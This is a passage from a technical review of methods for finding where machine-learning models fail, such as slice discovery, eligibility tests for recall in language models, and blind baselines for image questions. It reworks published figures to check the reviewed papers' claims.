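On Waterbirds, about half of Domino's top ten pictures came from the weak group, which might be enough for a person to recognise it. But the group made up only 5% of the whole cluster, so an evaluator could learn almost nothing about it from the cluster's error rate. An evaluator who spots a likely feature in the top pictures should label other pictures for that feature and calculate the model's accuracy on those.

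Konforti and colleagues' own algorithm, CB-SLICE, scored between 78% and 100% on the top-ten measure. It works only on models that first predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then derive the answer from them. It also clusters only the model's mistakes, and part of its lead may come from the fact that weak groups make up a larger share of the mistakes than of the data.

Results also depend on how researchers design the test. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery* used synthetic pictures, which let the researchers control every weakness in the model. How well an algorithm found these weaknesses depended on how many there were, how specific they were, which features defined them, and the algorithm's settings. Tests with a single planted weakness were easier, so they may make an algorithm seem more effective than it would be on a real model with several.

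### Whether people can use the results

A cluster helps only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computer science students to interpret the output of Domino and PlaneSpot for a model that detects objects in photographs. The students looked at 20 pictures per cluster and described a kind of picture they thought the model did badly on. For comparison, they did the same for random sets of mistakes, without knowing which sets were random.

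The researchers then looked for pictures that matched each description, and found enough to check 136 of the 180. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching pictures was at least 20 points lower than its accuracy on the object class overall.

| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random mistakes | 35% |

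Only Domino beat the random mistakes by a statistically significant margin. The check may also have been lenient, because the matching pictures came from the same collection that the algorithms had searched. Some of the failures that suggested a description may also have been used to confirm it.

Descriptions that fitted their clusters well were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. This is probably because the algorithms select mistakes, so they can show a student 20 failures on pictures of broccoli on pizza even if the model handles most such pictures well. Students also interpreted the same cluster differently. The three people who saw each cluster all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the clusters, and all three disagreed for 30%.

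Automatic descriptions of failing groups can also be wrong. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' tests with planted cues, Domino's top phrase was the group's exact name or a synonym in 41% of cases, and the name was among its top ten phrases in 55%. When Konforti and colleagues had Domino describe a cluster of women whom a model had misclassified by sex, its keywords included "man".

### Confirming a group on fresh data

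A search over many candidate groups exaggerates the worst of them, just as the lowest of many noisy scores does. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, built a procedure called JANUS to deal with this. It takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and splits the test inputs into a discovery half and a holdout half. In the discovery half it compares the error rates with and without each property. It then makes *decoys* by shuffling a property's yes and no labels at random among the inputs, which shows how large a difference chance alone can produce. For any threshold, it estimates the share of false findings as

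(L / K) × D / R

where L is the number of properties, K the number of decoys, and D and R are the numbers of decoys and real properties that pass the threshold. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, of which 10 and 2 pass, the estimate is 0.41 × 2 / 10, or about 8%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction in the holdout half.

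Repantis and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 160 questions in which the model had to find a code by looking things up in linked tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed the long-chain property and five more, four of which overlapped with it. On samples from two public benchmarks, an existing search tool reported groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed no properties.

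The check on the holdout half mattered more than the decoys. Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors many times so that no real pattern remained. In the worst of their three set-ups, the decoy method selected something in 23% of trials, and the holdout check cut this to 8.5%. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure did better on the same data, with 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after it.

These safeguards cause a small audit to miss most real failures. With about 150 inputs, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points in fewer than 10% of simulations. Even when the property split the inputs evenly, the difference had to be at least 36 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. An audit of this size would probably miss model 1's 30-point drop on cue-conflicting inputs, so finding no confirmed groups is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

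### Predicting missing records

Sometimes evaluators know which attributes matter but the records don't contain them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, propose a method called CAPRA for medical images that lack details such as the patient's age, the camera or the image quality. It trains a predictor for each attribute and corrects its probabilities on a small set of images with complete records:

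corrected probability = (1 − λ) × (predictor's probability) + λ × (observed frequency)

The evaluator first corrects for the predictor's overconfidence by averaging its probability with the observed frequency, which is how often images with the same prediction really had that value. The parameter λ sets the weights in this average. If the predictor is 90% sure that an image is sharp, but only 70% of the images it called sharp were, then λ = 0.5 gives 80%. The evaluator can then score the model on the predicted groups. On retina photographs, having records for 2 to 5% of the images gave most of the benefit.

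| | Retina | Skin | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement of predicted with recorded groups | 83.3% | 81.7% | 70.5% |
| Performance gap between recorded groups | 4.9 points | 33.4 points | 6.3 points |
| Performance gap between predicted groups | 19.0 points | 10.8 points | 22.5 points |

An auditor needs an estimated gap that matches the true one, whereas the researchers treat a smaller gap as a better result. CAPRA overstated the gap more than threefold on the retina and chest X-ray datasets and understated it by two thirds on the skin dataset. Its groups were more useful for retraining. Adding CAPRA to five existing methods raised worst-group accuracy in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and dataset.

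CAPRA can find only groups defined by attributes that someone has chosen, so it suits cues that an evaluator already suspects and can label in a few hundred images.

### What a network's features may leave out

GEORGE and PlaneSpot cluster a model's own features. Halimi and colleagues argue that this can miss important failures. During training, a network learns to ignore *nuisance variables*, such as scanner noise, that don't affect the correct answer. Its features may then barely reflect these variables, even if they sometimes cause mistakes.

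Halimi and colleagues cluster the X-rays without using the network. A Fourier transform splits each X-ray into patterns from coarse to fine, and the program records the average strength at each level of fineness. It then groups X-rays whose strength profiles have a similar shape, regardless of overall brightness. For pleural effusion in one collection, they report a group with an AUC of 0.645. When they divided the same images by age, sex or direction of view, every group had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.87.

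The comparison is less impressive than it looks because the score of 0.645, against an overall AUC of 0.835, exactly matches that of the leftover group, into which the researchers had merged every cluster with fewer than ten images. These X-rays were unusual, but not necessarily in the same way. Across nine combinations of disease and collection, the leftover group did worse than average in seven and better in two. The researchers didn't confirm any group on new images, and neither the patients' recorded details nor the images' appearance readily explained the differences.

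The argument about features is also weaker for shortcuts than for other failures, because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it somewhere. Eyuboglu and colleagues' results fit this. When they clustered a classifier's own features instead of CLIP embeddings, the top-ten score fell by nearly 15 points on average, but by much less when the planted weakness was a cue. A model's features may therefore be a reasonable place to look for the cue itself. A variable such as blur, which can determine whether the model can use the intended mechanism, may be easier to find in the image.

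### OODSelect

OODSelect, the method behind Salaudeen and colleagues' study of hidden shortcut failures, compares many models, whereas the methods described so far examine one at a time. It starts from the tendency, called *accuracy-on-the-line*, for models that are more accurate on familiar data to also be more accurate on new data.

Models that score higher on familiar data can also have higher average scores on new images, even when they do worse on some of those images. Suppose three models score 80%, 85% and 90% on familiar data. On four fifths of the new images they score 70%, 76% and 82%, but on the remaining fifth they score 50%, 44% and 38%. Their scores over all the new images are 66%, 69.6% and 73.2%, which hides the reversed order on the remaining fifth.

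OODSelect searches for such a part. The researchers train many models on the familiar data and record which new images each one gets right. The program then gives every new image j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted images) + λ × (S − Σ s_j)²

The first term is the correlation across models, after a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The second keeps the number of selected images close to a chosen size S. The program selects the images using 60% of the models, tunes its settings on another 20%, and calculates the final correlation on the remaining 20%.

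Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models on Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. The models learned from images taken at three locations and were tested on images from a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 over all 6,122 images from the fourth location and −0.77 on a selected 1,000 of them. The selected images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the rest looked more like the training images, with centred animals in daylight. The chest X-ray correlations given earlier, 0.86 overall and −0.60 on the selected images, come from the paper's main text.

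The detailed results in the appendix differ somewhat from those in the main text. They give −0.46 for the 55,000 X-rays, with a standard error of 0.14, and −0.83 for 50,000. They also include rank correlations, which use only the models' order and so limit the effect of a few extreme models. The table shows these results for the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues count as reversed.

| New data | Selected images or texts | Correlation, all | Correlation, selected | Rank correlation, selected |
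|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| VLCS (photographs of objects) | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
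| PACS (pictures in several styles) | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues say that using rank correlation doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for five of the seven rows. In the other two, hospital 5 and PACS, the rank correlation is positive, so a few models probably caused the apparent reversal. The result for the 1,000 images from Terra Incognita is also doubtful, because the rank correlation is only −0.22, with a standard error of 0.18. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, they wrote that accuracy-on-the-line "can be" an artifact of averaging, which fits these results better than the "is often" in another version.

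### Objections to OODSelect

The program selects images because they show the reversal, so Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether it also appeared in held-out models. The reversal was weaker but still present when these models had entirely different network designs. Subsets of different sizes, each selected separately, also overlapped more than random subsets would.

The controls with random and difficult images also support the result. With 10,000 chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for the selected images and 0.84 for random ones. For the images that the models most often got wrong, it was −0.37, so difficulty may explain some of the reversal but not most of it. The control with difficult images is uninformative for very small subsets, since its correlation is exactly zero for the hardest 1,000 X-rays, presumably because hardly any model got any of them right.

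These replies show that held-out models fail on the same images. The researchers didn't hold out any images, so the replies don't show whether the models would also fail on new images of the same kind. OODSelect returns a list of images without a rule for recognising others like them, so an evaluator needs a description of the group to confirm it on new data.

The method is weakest at describing the images it selects. Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what set these images apart, but the descriptions were inconsistent. One suggestion for VLCS, which contains photographs of things like cars and dogs, was "x-ray or radiographic". The researchers respond that there may be no words for many of the features that models use. For the chest X-rays, they could use patient records instead, though these give only clues to the cue involved. Miscellaneous pleural conditions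 were more common among the selected images (68%) than in the whole collection (61%), and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed.

The amount of computation is another obstacle, since the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. They answer that each dataset needs this only once and that they have published the subsets. That helps people who work with the same public data, but a hospital with its own X-rays would have to repeat the process. It might manage with fewer models, since on VLCS the correlation over all the new images became stable after about 1,010 of the 4,200 models.

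The reversal did not appear in vision-language models that classified the images without training on the task. Their correlations on the selected images were all positive, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on the tissue slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models were not trained specifically on the familiar data. Both sets may have been new to them, or both may have been in their online training data. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the published subsets are tests for models trained on those particular data, and a good score from another kind of model is weak evidence of robustness.

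*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. With a correlation that weak, models that do better on average tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the best model on average isn't necessarily the worst there.

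### From a failing group to a mechanism

Finding a cluster of mistakes doesn't show what caused them. Eyuboglu and colleagues planted rare subclasses, wrong labels and misleading cues, and Domino returns the same kind of output for all three, a set of inputs and a phrase naming something they share. That shared feature may not be what misled the model.

On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues' model correctly classified about 80% of the landbirds on water, so the background alone didn't decide its answers. In one cluster of landbirds that the model mistook for waterbirds, it had also misjudged the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. An evaluator who saw only landbirds beside lakes would probably have blamed the water. The researchers could trace the error to size because their model, unlike ordinary networks, derives its answers from named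 concepts.

A slice discovery algorithm misses a shortcut wherever the shortcut gives the right answer, as it does on most of model 1's regime B. A person who reads only a model's errors has the same problem.

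## Sorting inputs by whether the intended mechanism can apply

An evaluator can avoid this problem by sorting the inputs by whether they contain what the intended mechanism needs, before looking at any of the model's answers. For example, a model can recognise a collapsed lung by its edge only if the edge is visible on the X-ray, and it can repeat a name from earlier in a document only if the document has already mentioned that name.

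The literature has no settled name for this approach. Different papers call the resulting sets slices, key tokens or examples with sufficient context.

### Four kinds of input

An input may be eligible for the intended mechanism, for a shortcut, for both or for neither.

| Eligible for | If the model is right | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | It may have used either one | Neither mechanism worked properly |
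| Only the intended mechanism | It did more than follow the cue, unless it guessed | It followed the cue, lacks the ability or made a slip |
| Only the shortcut | It probably followed the cue, but may have guessed or remembered the answer | This is normal for a model that uses the intended mechanism |
| Neither | It guessed, remembered the answer or used some third mechanism | This is normal for any model |

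Of the 1,000 inputs in the constructed test, the 900 cue-agreeing ones belong in the first row if the intended mechanism could answer them all. Model 1, which takes the shortcut in regime B, scores 96.5% on them, and model 2, which never takes it, scores 93.5%, so a high score on such inputs is not evidence that a model uses the intended mechanism.

On inputs where only the intended mechanism could give the right answer, a model's wrong answers can help explain why it failed. If a task has ten possible answers and most of the model's wrong answers match the cue, the model probably followed the cue. This check is useless with only two possible answers, because when the cue points to the wrong answer, every wrong answer matches it.

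When only the shortcut could produce the right answer, a right answer suggests that the model relies on the shortcut. For example, some X-rays labelled as pneumothorax no longer show a collapsed lung but do show a chest drain, which a model can use as a shortcut to the label.

Models often answer correctly even where the intended mechanism can't apply. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, and sorted the questions by whether the supplied text contained enough information for a definite answer. When it didn't, leading models of the time still answered 35 to 62% of the questions correctly. The researchers think the models had learned many of these answers in training. Some questions had only two possible answers, some were ambiguous and the model guessed the right reading, and others required a step missing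 from the text, which the model supplied from its own knowledge.

These other routes can also produce right answers when the text is sufficient. Suppose they succeed on a share g of the ineligible inputs, and would succeed equally often on the eligible ones where the intended mechanism fails. If the model's accuracy on eligible inputs is a, the mechanism works on a share

m = (a − g) / (1 − g)

of them. An accuracy of 90% with g = 40% gives m = 83%. The assumption is a strong one, since facts that a document states plainly may also be facts that the model saw often in training.

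### Writing the test

1. State what the mechanism needs, precisely enough that two people would sort the same inputs the same way.
2. Write a test for it that ignores the model's answers.
3. Apply the test to every input, and score the model separately on those that pass and those that fail.
4. Check a sample of both sets by hand.

The test that sorts the inputs may use the correct answer but not the evaluated model's answer. If it rejected the inputs that the model got wrong, the model would do well on the rest by construction. The inputs that fail the test serve as a control. A model that does worse than other models on both sets is probably weaker in general, while one that does worse only on the inputs that pass probably has trouble with the intended mechanism.

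Joren and colleagues followed much the same steps. They call a text sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it. They labelled 115 difficult cases by hand, without using the right answers or any model's responses, and then looked for an automatic labeller that matched their labels. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched them in 93% of cases (95% Wilson interval 87% to 96%), and a simple search for the right answer in the text matched them in 81%. Sufficiency is slightly broader than eligibility, because a text can be sufficient but mistaken, and a model that reads such a text faithfully is marked wrong.

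If eligible inputs are rare, checking the rejected inputs by hand requires a large sample. Suppose the test accepts 2% of the inputs, and the evaluator reads 100 of the rejected ones and finds no mistakes. The Wilson interval for the share of rejected inputs that are mistakes still extends to 3.7%, so the test could have missed more eligible inputs than it found.

### Recall in language models

The clearest example of this approach concerns *associative recall*, the ability to look up something from earlier in the text. Most language models do this with attention, which compares each token with every earlier one. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length, so researchers have developed designs that need less. One of them, Hyena, combines earlier tokens using filters that stay the same for every text.

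Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained models of both kinds on the same 10 billion tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. They counted a token as a *recall hit* if it met two conditions:

- It completes a pair of adjacent tokens that has already appeared in the same text.
- That pair appeared at most 1,250 times in the training data.

The first condition makes the token eligible for recall. The second excludes common pairs such as "of the", which a model could predict by memorisation instead. Most hits should therefore be predictable by recall but not by memorisation.

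One text names a bistro, Maison Bergey, and names it again more than 700 tokens later. Given "Maison Ber" at the second mention, an attention model with about 350 million parameters correctly predicted "gey". RWKV, one of the designs that use less compute than attention, predicted "nd".

Hits made up 6.4% of the tokens. The table gives the perplexity on each set, where lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens |
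|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 |
| Attention | 360 million | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Hyena | 358 million | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |

The smaller attention and Hyena models have similar overall perplexity. On the hits, the attention model's perplexity is 2.16 and Hyena's is 5.00, which correspond to typical probabilities of 46% and 20% for the right token.

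To find out how much of the overall gap comes from the hits, one has to compare losses, because losses average over tokens and perplexities don't. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity:

overall gap = log 11.60 − log 11.01 = 0.052

part due to hits = 0.064 × (log 5.00 − log 2.16) = 0.064 × 0.839 = 0.054

The hits therefore account for the whole gap. Their contribution can exceed the gap because Hyena did slightly better than attention on the other tokens, which contribute 0.936 × (log 12.28 − log 12.45) = −0.013. The two parts add up to 0.041 instead of 0.052, so the published numbers aren't perfectly consistent, but the hits' contribution is larger than either total.

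The result is less clear for the larger pair. Arora and colleagues attribute 98% of that gap to hits, but the same formula applied to their published perplexities gives about 65%. Their average of 82% across the designs that use less compute is best treated as approximate. The difference on hits is clear. An attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity on them (2.41) than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (3.43).

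Two further results support the view that these tokens require recall. The gap between the designs was largest for the pairs that were rarest in training, where memory of the training data could help least. The researchers also added a few attention layers to a simple model of the kind that needs less compute, and applied them only to tokens that had already occurred in the text. At the smaller size, this cut the perplexity on hits from 8.68 to 2.70, while attention at random positions cut it only to 5.33. At the larger size, targeted attention cut it from 5.98 to 2.35, and random attention didn't help.

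Hyena lacks an ability, and the other 93.6% of tokens hide this in the average score. The gap is not evidence of a shortcut, because nobody has identified a misleading cue that Hyena follows on the hits. An evaluator who found the same gap in another model would need a separate test to determine whether it came from a missing ability or a shortcut.

The weakness also affects practical tasks. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina and colleagues, 2024) compared an attention model with 1.3 billion parameters to Mamba, a design that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. The Mamba model had 2.8 billion parameters and six times as much training text, and it matched the attention model in perplexity. Yet it averaged 42.8% on six tasks that require looking things up in a text, against 47.8% for the attention model. Showing each model the text and question twice raised Mamba's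 average to 52.6% and the attention model's to 57.8%, so the gap remained.

### The gap in newer models

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) repeated the analysis in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained an attention model and four newer fixed-memory models, each with about 340 million parameters, on 15 billion tokens of educational web pages. By the same definition, 1.7% of the tokens in a held-out sample were hits. On hits, the fixed-memory models' losses were 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the attention model's (a nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with natural logarithms). On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

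The table shows how much higher the loss was than with attention for two of the four, DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

| Tokens | Number | DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hits | 15,712,918 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| All hits | 273,070 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Hits with the earlier pair 1–511 tokens back | 226,922 | +0.12 | +0.07 |
| Hits with the earlier pair at least 512 tokens back | 46,148 | +0.46 | +0.33 |

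Averaged over all tokens, KDA's loss is about 0.018 nats lower than attention's, so someone choosing by perplexity would pick KDA, although it is worse on every row of hits. On the distant hits, which make up 0.3% of the sample, KDA's loss is 0.33 nats higher, which means it typically gives the right token only 72% of the probability that attention does.

Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested whether the definition of a hit identifies what recall needs. They split second mentions of rare tokens by whether the preceding token was the same as at the first mention. When the mentions were at least 512 tokens apart, the fixed-memory models trailed attention by 0.52 to 0.85 nats if the preceding token matched, but by only 0.02 to 0.20 nats if it didn't. An earlier mention of the answer therefore exposes the weakness only if the text also repeats the token that leads up to it.

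A benchmark can miss the weakness for the same reason. The researchers replaced the answers in documents from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with unrelated words, so that a model could produce the new answer only by reading the document. When they asked the original question, the attention model gave the new answer 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When they instead supplied the four words just before the answer in the document, which exact recall needs, the figures rose to 73.8% and 60.3%. The gap between the models grew from 2 to 13.5 percentage points.

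A low score on eligible inputs doesn't prove that a design can't use the mechanism. A single DeltaNet layer of the size used in these models, trained only on recall, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. In another experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed only the last fifth of ordinary training, repeating some sentences within the text and giving more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a longer context. This closed the gap on distant hits between all four fixed-memory models and ordinarily trained attention, but made general perplexity somewhat worse. The weakness therefore probably arises because ordinary text contains too few hits for models to learn the skill well, much as an intended feature stays underlearned when cue-conflicting examples are rare.

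### Tokens that need distant text

Well before *Zoology*, researchers asked which predictions benefit from distant text. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that an older type of network could use about 200 tokens of context and copied nearby words much more easily than distant ones. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) found that text beyond the last 2,000 tokens improved predictions of only some tokens, and in superficial ways.

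LongPPL, the measure from Fang and colleagues that averages perplexity over key tokens, turns this question into an eligibility test. With the default settings, a token counts as key if a reference model's predictions from the whole document (long context) and from only the last few thousand tokens (short context) satisfy

log P(token | long context) − log P(token | short context) > 2

and

log P(token | long context) > −2

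The first condition requires the longer context to make the token at least 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the longer context, which excludes tokens that are still very hard to predict. Fang and colleagues checked the rule on a task where the positions of the answers were known. Comparing the token's probability under the two contexts separated answer tokens from the rest with 85.6% accuracy, and also considering its probability under the longer context raised this to 98.2%. Without the second condition, LongPPL's correlation with scores on one benchmark of long-document tasks weakened from −0.96 to −0.34.

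The choice of which tokens to score can greatly change a model's rank. Of the nine models that Fang and colleagues compared, CLEX-7B had the second-best ordinary perplexity but the worst LongPPL.

The second condition also explains why a model must not select its own key tokens. If it did, it would have given every selected token a probability of at least 13.5%, so its LongPPL could not exceed 7.4 however badly it used long documents. When the nine models selected their own tokens, their scores all fell between 1.64 and 1.92, compared with 2.08 to 3.70 when a separate reference model selected them.

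In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of continuing a model's training on long documents. They added a control set of tokens that the reference model predicted well but slightly better from the short context. Snapshots from training at a constant learning rate had higher perplexity on the key tokens than models whose learning rate had gradually decreased. The snapshots were also worse on the control set, so the weakness was general. Without the control set, it would have looked like a problem with long documents. Averaging the last four snapshots removed most of the weakness on both sets.

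Scores become unstable when few tokens pass the test. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that documents with fewer than ten key tokens sometimes produced extremely high LongPPL values, and it excludes those documents. Excluding them steadies the average but limits the result to documents that often refer back to distant text.

### Errors in the test

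*Zoology*'s test counts only exact repeats as recall. Arora and colleagues point out that it misses looser kinds, such as a pair in which a synonym replaces one of the words. In their example, someone can't afford an iPhone and buys an Android phone instead. Much later in the text, a model should predict that the Android phone was "cheaper", which requires remembering that the topic was cost. The test classes such tokens as "other", so equal scores on the "other" tokens don't prove that two models are equally good at every kind of recall.

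The test also includes tokens that a model can predict without recall. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments, DeltaNet correctly predicted about half of the tokens in a passage it had not seen, using only the preceding words. Restricting the test to rare pairs reduces this problem, but a rare name may still be easy to complete from its first few letters. A correct answer on one hit is therefore weaker evidence of recall than a large difference between two models across all hits.

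False positives distort the score most when eligible inputs are rare. If 2% of the inputs are eligible and the test wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, a third of the accepted inputs are ineligible (0.98 of every 2.98). A model with 20% accuracy on eligible inputs and 90% on the others would then score 43% on the accepted set, which would make its failure on eligible inputs look much milder than it is.

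The thresholds are arbitrary too. Nothing special happens when a pair has appeared 1,250 times in training, and the same threshold selects different shares of different datasets. Lindqvist and Orvieto applied it to two collections of text, each tokenized in two ways.

| Text | Llama-2 tokens | GPT-2 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| The Pile, without copyrighted parts | 3.8% | 4.3% |

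None of these matches the 6.4% in *Zoology*, which used the full Pile. Shares of hits are comparable between studies only if the studies used the same text and the same tokens. An evaluator can check whether a conclusion depends on the threshold by repeating the analysis with several values, as Fang and colleagues did for LongPPL. Lowering the first threshold from 2 to 1 weakened the correlation with one benchmark from −0.84 to −0.69. When they also tightened the second from −2 to −1, the correlation was −0.87. The ranking of the nine models depended more on the reference model. Mistral-7B scored better than Qwen2-7B when the reference was Qwen2-72B-Instruct (2.68 against 2.99), but worse when it was Mistral Large 2 (3.49 against 2.73).

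A reference model also limits which failures the test can find, because the key set leaves out tokens that need distant text but that the reference model can't predict. LongPPL can therefore show that a model falls short of the reference model, but it would miss most of what a better model can do that the reference model can't. *Zoology*'s rule avoids this limit because it only counts repeated pairs, though it covers a much narrower kind of recall.

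## Identifying inputs that a shortcut could answer

An evaluator also has to find out which inputs a model could answer using a shortcut. One way is to withhold the part of the input that the intended mechanism needs, such as the picture in a question about a picture, and check whether the model still answers correctly. Another is to search the training data for a direct link between the question and the answer, which the model could have memorised.

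### Hypothesis-only baselines

Withholding tests became common in research on *natural language inference*. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). SNLI, the first large English dataset for the task, has 570,000 sentence pairs. Its makers took the premises from image captions and had online workers write hypotheses for each label.

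The workers habitually used certain words for certain labels. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) reports that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" were common in contradictions, while "instrument" and "touching" were more common in entailments. A classifier can use such words to predict the label without reading the premise.

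In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues reached 67.0% accuracy on SNLI using only the hypotheses. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, reached 70.1% the same way with BERT, a stronger network that scored 88.3% when given both sentences. Guessing among the three labels gives about 33%, so BERT could get about two thirds of its advantage over guessing from the hypothesis alone.

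To build a *partial-input baseline*, researchers remove the same part from every training and test example, then train a new model on what is left. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) describes similar results in reading comprehension, where Kaushik and Lipton (2018) beat the best models of the time on several datasets using only part of the input.

### Image questions without the image

For models that take both images and text, evaluators usually skip the training and send the model the question without the image, called a *blind* test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro using six benchmarks, without telling the models that anything was missing. The models often described images that didn't exist. On average, they kept 70 to 80% of the accuracy they had with the images.

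That ratio exaggerates what the text gives away, because guessing also gets some questions right. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) therefore subtracts the chance level from both scores:

corrected retention = (accuracy without image − chance) / (accuracy with image − chance)

On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy but only a third of its advantage over guessing. The table applies the formula to the published results for three of Asadi and colleagues' models. The calculation uses a chance score of 25% for MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with four options each, and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), whose questions have up to five options.

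| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Simple retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |
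| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 25% |

On all three benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them. Asadi and colleagues write that every model's blind accuracy was higher than its gain from the images, but these figures contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on the two medical and biological benchmarks. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% blind and gained 36.7 points from the images. The blind figures come from a later experiment in the same paper, which may have used separate runs.

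Newer models show the same pattern. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on science questions, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. Together they answered 35.5% correctly with the images. Without the images, they answered 21.0% correctly and pointed out that the image was missing in only 9.2% of their replies. In *VMMU* (2025), commercial models averaged 51.5% on Vietnamese exam questions without the visual material. That was about 21 points lower than with it, but still about twice the chance level of 25.9%. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (2026) found that models could often answer questions about traffic accidents without the video.

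The wording of the prompt affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Benchmark designers often use this kind of prompt to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. Evaluators should use the same wording as in the normal test.

Empty replies also complicate the test. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions asked without their images. Counting those replies as wrong would have made the images look more necessary than they were. The researchers excluded them, which left GPT-5.5 results for only 805 of 4,751 questions, and those were not a random sample.

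A small gain from the image doesn't prove that a question can be answered without it. The same study tested five models and found that images added 77.3 points on DocVQA, which asks about documents, but only 1.2 on MedXpertQA-MM. But in Asadi and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro gained 40 points from the images on MedXpertQA-MM. The five models may not have been able to interpret the medical images, and a limit of 128 tokens per answer (512 for one model) left them little room to reason.

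### Where blind answers come from

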